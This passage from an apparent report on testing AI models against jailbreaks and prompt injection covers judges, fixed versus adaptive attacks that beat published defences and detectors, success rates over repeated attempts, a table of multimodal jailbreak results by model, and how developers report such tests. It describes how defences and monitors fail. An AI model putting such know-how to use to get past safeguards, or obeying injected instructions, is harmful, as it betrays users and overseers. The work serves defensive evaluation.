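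Hu and colleagues also risked using a judge that misses the same dangers as the models it grades. They used GPT-4o to grade answers on VLSBench, where GPT-4o itself answered safely only 21.4 per cent of the time. Grading is easier than answering, though, because the judge is instructed to look for danger.

A program can detect some harms without a judge. It can compare the total that the invoice reader reports with the false one on the supplier's list, or check whether a payment went out. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, uses some fixed checks like these. Testing for the outcome the company fears also avoids arguments about whether an answer was harmful enough to count.

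### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but many had used a fixed collection of known attacks or a general search method that took no account of the defence. Nasr's team adapted their attacks to each defence and used much more computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

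Two defences that mark or repeat the trusted part of a prompt had held the success rate of a benchmark's fixed attacks to as little as 1 per cent, but adaptive attacks beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2 per cent for fixed attacks to 96 per cent for adaptive ones. DataSentinel, the detector that caught every attack in Sun and colleagues' test with almost no false alarms, failed against adaptive attacks in every case.

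Knowing the defence helped the attacker, but not always by much. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task to check whether hidden instructions are controlling it. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one with full details of the method succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Keeping such a defence secret would have lowered the attacker's success rate by about 19 percentage points.

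In the tests of separate detectors, the automated search had an unusual advantage because it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product would normally hide. But people with limited feedback also got past the detectors. More than 500 took part in a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran. Together they broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 per cent. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so this doesn't show that a lone attacker would do as well.

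The study tests whether a determined attacker can break a defence, but not how much that would cost or whether a criminal would bother. Critics of unrealistic threat models would want to know those things too. Nasr and colleagues themselves say weak detectors are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

These experiments used text, but a fixed set is probably no better for testing attacks on pictures, since Zhang and colleagues largely overcame JPEG compression once they accounted for it.

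A company can't run such a search for every model update. It could run a fixed set of attacks after each update to catch new faults quickly, and pay people to try new attacks before a major release. Only the tests with new attacks support a claim about attackers who adapt.

### One attempt or many

A success rate per attempt says little about safety without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

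$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A supplier who sends one invoice a month gets 12 attempts a year, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 per cent. Someone attacking a public chatbot may get thousands of attempts.

Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose one kind of task in 100 always fails under attack and the other 99 never do. The average is again 1 per cent, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task still succeed only 1 per cent of the time. In general, if task $i$ fails with probability $p_i$ on each attempt and the average of these probabilities is $\bar p$, then

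$$\text{average of } \big[1-(1-p_i)^n\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

The simple formula therefore overstates the danger when tasks differ in difficulty. It can understate the danger when the attacker learns from each failure.

According to Superalign's summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8 per cent of single attack attempts succeeded against an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface. If the attempts were independent, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards, so some tasks were much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment with terminal tools, the rate was zero even after 200 attempts.

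The attack success rate after one attempt would have made the computer agent look reasonably safe, and the coding result would have made the model look immune. Neither figure can replace the other. Comparing them can't isolate the effect of reading a screen, because the tasks and tools also differed.

When the company tests the invoice reader, it can set the number of attempts to match the threat model. It can also reduce the number of attempts a real attacker gets. If one suspicious total sends a supplier's later invoices to a person, a cheating supplier has few chances, though the model is no harder to fool.

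### How the choice of attacks changes the result

A test with many attempts can still mislead if they are all of one kind. Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026), in *PHANTOM*, released 47,524 ready-made jailbreaks that combine an image with text. They used six open models to generate the attacks, then tried a fixed set of 1,100 from each of five families on those models and others. The table gives the percentage that succeeded, and its last column is a simple average of the other five.

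| Model | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Family 4 | Family 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22 | 27 | 96 | 19 | 51 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 9 | 56 | 71 | 78 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 33 | 3 | 63 | 75 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 | 26 | 15 | 67 | 78 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 | 53 | 43 | 37 | 66 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 30 | 76 | 61 | 79 | 52 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40 | 19 | 86 | 77 | 69 | 58 |
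| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 38 | 85 | 71 | 83 | 65 |

Someone who tested only the first family of attacks would conclude that Claude became much less safe between versions 4.6 and 4.7, but the success rate for the third family fell from 56 to 3 per cent. With 1,100 attacks in each family, chance can't explain differences this large.

The highest success rate among attack families is a better guide to the danger than the average, because an attacker who can try several families will settle on the one that works. Gemma-4-26B ties with Claude Opus 4.7 for the lowest average, and Gallivanone and colleagues call Gemma clearly the most robust of the open models. But one attack family succeeds against it 96 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the table. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest maximum, at 66 per cent.

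The last three families put the harmful text inside the picture, and they were generally the most effective. But Gemma-4-31B, a larger relative of the model in the table, refused 99.5 per cent of requests written plainly in an image. A model can handle plain requests well and still fail when they are disguised, so an evaluation should test both.

The attacks also transferred from open models to closed ones far better than the computed images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the pictures in these attacks contain meaningful content, which any capable model can interpret. Since nobody adapted the attacks to the closed models, a persistent attacker would probably do better than the results in the table.

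Two scoring choices might affect the models' ranking. Gallivanone and colleagues used a single automatic judge to decide what was harmful, and they say that the harmful material usually appeared inside longer answers with harmless context. They also counted an empty reply as a failed attack. Claude models returned many more empty replies than GPT models, probably because of filters separate from the model. Counting empty replies this way is fair when scoring a product, but it can't show how the model would behave without the filters.

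Tests of agents raise the same difficulty. PromptArmor describes *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, a company that tested the model with any other known benchmark would have reported an attack success rate of zero. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that its test is the hardest, but anyone can check the claim by running another benchmark.

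### What developers publish

Developers publish safety results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, and states which version each test used. It reports results for harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations, and for prompt injection against agents. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

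The prompt-injection results come under three headings, which Anthropic calls "surfaces": coding, computer use and browser use. No heading in the safety chapters divides the results by modality, and the contents list "multimodal" only as a kind of capability. According to the outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection in agentic systems.

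Sorting results by surface helps a customer who wants to know whether a browser agent is safe to use, but it is less useful for working out why an agent fails. A browser agent may read a page both as text and as a screenshot, and combining the two into one success rate could hide a large difference between them. In Wu and colleagues' shopping experiment, the same agent failed four times as often when the seller changed the listing's words as when the seller altered a photograph. Developers who record the form in which each hostile instruction arrived could publish this breakdown without new experiments.

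Anthropic's testing accounts better for attackers who adapt. The contents of its card for Claude Sonnet 5 list tests of "robustness against adaptive attackers across surfaces" and a live bug bounty, in which outsiders look for successful attacks. These are much closer to what Nasr and colleagues recommend than a fixed list is.

According to The Decoder, no attack on browser agents succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's card for Opus 5, prompt injection is the area of agent safety that improved most.

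No successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive but doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents will face, the true rate could be as high as 2.3 per cent, at which there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no successes ($0.977^{129} \approx 0.05$). The Gray Swan figure of 2.0 per cent depends on the limit of 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, it would rise to about 13 per cent after 100. Anthropic wrote of an earlier model, in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, that prompt injection was "far from" solved.

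According to OpenAI figures reported by Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks but 97.13 per cent of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. The indirect attacks therefore succeeded nearly 300 times as often (2.87 per cent against 0.01 per cent). If attempts were independent, an indirect attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

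That division fits the view that the source of content matters more than its format. But the two figures don't show whether the text and pictures on a web page are equally dangerous. A developer could report both distinctions in one table, with sources as rows and modalities as columns.

### What official frameworks leave open

The NIST taxonomy supplies most of the headings for a test plan, but a tester has to add the modalities. The tester also has to decide how many attempts to allow for each attack and what result is good enough.

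The way companies comply with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI affects how they test. Anthropic's compliance framework, which also covers California's law on frontier AI, deals with assessing and mitigating systemic risk "across key risk categories" and includes the use of outside evaluators. Sorting by risk makes sense for harms such as help with weapons, which could arise through any input. But a result for a whole category doesn't show that testers tried speech, pictures and combinations of the two. Developers could state which modalities the testers used for each category and which they left out.

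### What goes untested

The research that testers draw on has large gaps in video as well as audio. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, only 4 specifically target video, and only 7 use no visual input.

The studies are more evenly spread across attack goals. The attacks aim to cause wrong answers in 20 studies, produce forbidden output in 21, control the model's behaviour in 14 and interfere with its training in 11, with one study counted twice. The nine studies on audio can hardly cover all four goals well at three levels of knowledge. Jain and colleagues included only peer-reviewed work, so newer research may fill some of the gaps.

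A developer of a voice assistant therefore has few published attacks to reuse, and if those attacks rarely succeed, that may mostly be because little effort has gone into finding better ones. The invoice company can reuse attacks that make a model describe the wrong picture, but it would have to build its own test of whether a supplier can change one number and leave the rest of the page intact.
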